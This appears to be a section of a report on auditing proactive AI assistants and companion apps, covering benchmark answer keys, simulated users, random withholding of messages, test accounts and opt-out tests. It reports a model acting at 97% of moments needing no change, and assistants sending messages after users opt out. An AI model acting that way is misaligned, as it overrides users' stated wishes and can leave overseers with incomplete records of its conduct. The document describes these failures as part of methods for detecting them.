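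The mix of test cases matters as much as the formula. *From Reactive to Proactive* (2026) tests voice assistants on 1,182 recordings, balanced between moments that call for speech and moments that don't. If half of all moments called for a message, the system with 600 messages would have a precision of about 94% instead of 25%, with the same recall and false positive rate. A buyer who relied on the 94% would get many more unnecessary messages than expected.

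ProAgentBench has the most natural answer key, since it relies on moments when people chose to consult an AI. But those people already knew they had something to ask. An assistant that predicted every such moment would save its users some typing, but it might never tell them about things they didn't know to ask about, such as a price cut.

In ProEvent, software reads people's chats and keeps their calendars up to date, so acting means changing the calendar rather than sending a message. Li and colleagues scripted how each event would change, then had a language model write chats to match. This gives a definite answer, at every moment, to whether the calendar should change. Human testers missed 1.6% of the moments that required a change and never made one when none was required. DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to be more proactive, missed 1.4% but made changes at 97% of the moments that required none.

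HALO tests newer models than the other four benchmarks do, and it gives credit for staying silent. Its judges rejected 3,575 of 8,000 responses, 61% of them because they came too early or went too far. Gemini 3.8 Flash did nothing in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the moments where both were tested, the older model stepped in far more often, and its share of acceptable responses was 15 percentage points lower. Qwen3.8-27B was never marked down for failing to act because it almost never stayed silent, but only 55% of its responses were acceptable.

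Software can sometimes guess when to speak without understanding anything. *Speak When You See It* (2026) examined tests in which an assistant watches someone do a task and must comment at the right time. In one set of cooking videos, 91% of the comments on mistakes came at the end of a step. The paper built a comparison program that had no access to the video and relied on elapsed time. At one setting, adding the usual length of steps in the training recipes raised the program's best score from 0.097 to 0.239, where 1 is perfect. Any claim about good timing should include a comparison with such a program.

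### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users make testing cheaper and easier, but they are poor judges of how annoying an assistant is. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* acknowledges that its simulated users may not reproduce fatigue, moods or divided attention, and that they do not vary in how much they trust an assistant. Its tests also last at most ten turns, which is too short to show whether people would tire of the assistant over time.

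Simulated users also spread their requests too evenly. Tang and colleagues measured this with a burstiness score

*B* = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap between one request and the next, and σ is the standard deviation of those gaps. Perfectly regular requests score −1, random ones about 0, and tightly clustered ones close to 1. Real people scored 0.787. A language model that chose when to ask from the same possible moments scored 0.166. People may ask five questions in ten minutes and then nothing all afternoon, so an assistant tuned on simulated users could interrupt the quiet hours. Training on real records also worked better. It raised one small model's accuracy at predicting when people would seek help from 57% to 74%, while the same amount of synthetic data raised it only to 62%.

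A test made of separate moments cannot measure annoyance that builds up. HALO resets its simulated world before each moment, so its judges grade a tenth reminder as though the first nine had never happened. To address this, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, built Proactivity-Gym, a test with ten scenarios that each last 7 to 10 simulated days. The simulated user's trust can change with what the assistant has done before. They also asked 30 people about similar situations. People's trust fell sharply when the assistant took more or less initiative than they preferred just once, even if it got the task right, and did not always recover when the assistant returned to the level they preferred. Trust ratings from language models acting as judges largely failed to reflect this and mostly followed how well the assistant had done the task.

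### Withholding messages at random

The best way to measure how messages affect real people is to withhold some messages at random. After the software decides to send a message and the contact permission allows it, a random draw blocks a fixed share of these messages. The people who receive a message and those who don't are alike on average, because the software had decided to message all of them and the draw alone determined who was left out.

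Suppose a company withholds half of 600 messages about changed appointments. Of the 300 people who receive one, 120 adjust their plans within an hour. Of the 300 who don't, 90 do so anyway because they saw the clinic's email. Without this comparison, the company might have credited its messages with all 120 changes, or 40%, but the difference between the groups is only 10 percentage points. With groups of this size, the true effect could be from about 2 to 18 points.

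The outcome has to be something that can happen without the message, such as catching a flight, sleeping through the night or phoning a friend. Replies and taps don't work as outcomes because they can only happen after a message arrives.

Randomly deciding whether to send each message cannot detect effects that build up over weeks, because a lonely user who misses one check-in in ten still receives the other nine. To measure loneliness or reliance, researchers would have to assign each person to a version that writes first or one that waits, as the LOVOT trial in care homes does. Participants should agree to this beforehand, and the company should never withhold an emergency alert.

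To measure missed needs, a company could send a small random share of the harmless messages that fell just below the threshold for sending and ask people whether they were glad to get them.

### Comparing lonely users with others

To check whether an app contacts lonely people more, an auditor needs a measure of loneliness that doesn't come from the app's own guesses. Volunteers could fill in a standard questionnaire for a researcher, and the company could give the researcher only the number of decision points and messages for each person, without needing to know who was lonely.

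The auditor needs both numbers. In the earlier invented example, lonely users received 5.7 messages a day and other users 1.3. If the software had spoken at 5% of decision points in both groups, the difference would come from lonely people using the app more and so setting off more triggers. If it had spoken at 10% of decision points for lonely users and 4% for the others, it would be treating the two groups differently. The auditor should also check how messages are spread within the lonely group, because the average could include a few people who receive dozens a day and others in deep distress who receive none.

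### Test accounts and opt-outs

Auditors can learn some of this without the company's help. They could set up 20 accounts with the same age, interests and opening conversations, then run them for six weeks, with half answering most messages and the other half answering none. If the accounts that answer receive more and more messages, the app is probably responding to their replies. If the silent accounts still receive messages in the sixth week, the app has no effective rule for when to stop.

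Tests need to run for weeks because many rules take that long to become apparent. A one-day test could not distinguish Meta's limit of one follow-up from a policy of sending a message every week indefinitely.

Assistants that respond to email and calendars are hard to audit with a test account, because the account has no real activity. The auditor can plant events, such as a cancelled flight, a price cut and a dozen advertisements, and decide beforehand which ones the assistant should message the user about. Oh and colleagues tested Jarvis this way, and their records of its decisions also let them work out why it had wrongly stayed silent.

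Testing an opt-out is simpler, because the correct number of messages afterwards is zero. The auditor switches off unprompted contact, repeats the events that used to produce messages, and monitors notifications, emails, texts and any loudspeaker for a month. The test should cover messages already in a queue, as well as an app update and a move to a new phone, either of which might restore the old settings. Using a separate account, the auditor should also ask the assistant in ordinary words to stop, since many people will never open the settings. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, counts acting after the user has refused as a distinct type of failure.

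A single message sent after an opt-out proves a fault, but a test on only a few accounts can easily miss the fault. If a bug affects one account in 50, a test with 20 accounts has a two-in-three chance of missing it. The company could search the logs of all its users for the same fault in minutes.

### Who can carry out an audit?

| Auditor | What it can see or do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Read every decision point; withhold messages at random | Independence, since it chooses which figures to publish |
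| Regulator | Demand whatever records its legal powers cover | Records of silences, if the company never kept them |
| Outside researcher | Run test accounts; study volunteers' phones | The silences, thresholds and data behind each message |
| Care provider | Watch how a person reacts in the room | Access to the software, unless its contract requires it |

Only Edith's carer can see her go to the front door to look for the voice. But a carer sees few users and cannot tell whether the robot frightens people elsewhere. An agency that buys hundreds of robots could find out more by making access to the logs a condition of the purchase. The reports on crisis referrals that American states require will not replace those logs.

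Rauh and colleagues audited five companion apps using accounts that nobody could trace to them, so the companies had no obvious way to treat the accounts differently. In the later rounds, two researchers assessed each app independently. They could record the notifications that arrived but not the times an app could have sent one and didn't, so nobody can calculate precision or recall from the audit.

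Other outsiders have tested companion apps for a wider range of risks. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique produced with the European consumer organisation BEUC, examined Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) sets out the threats these apps pose.

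A regulator and an outside researcher could audit a system better together than separately. The researcher would run test accounts for six weeks and keep every message that arrived. The regulator would then identify those accounts to the company for the first time and demand their logs. If a message the researcher had received was missing from the logs, the regulator would have reason to doubt the company's records of when the system stayed silent, too.
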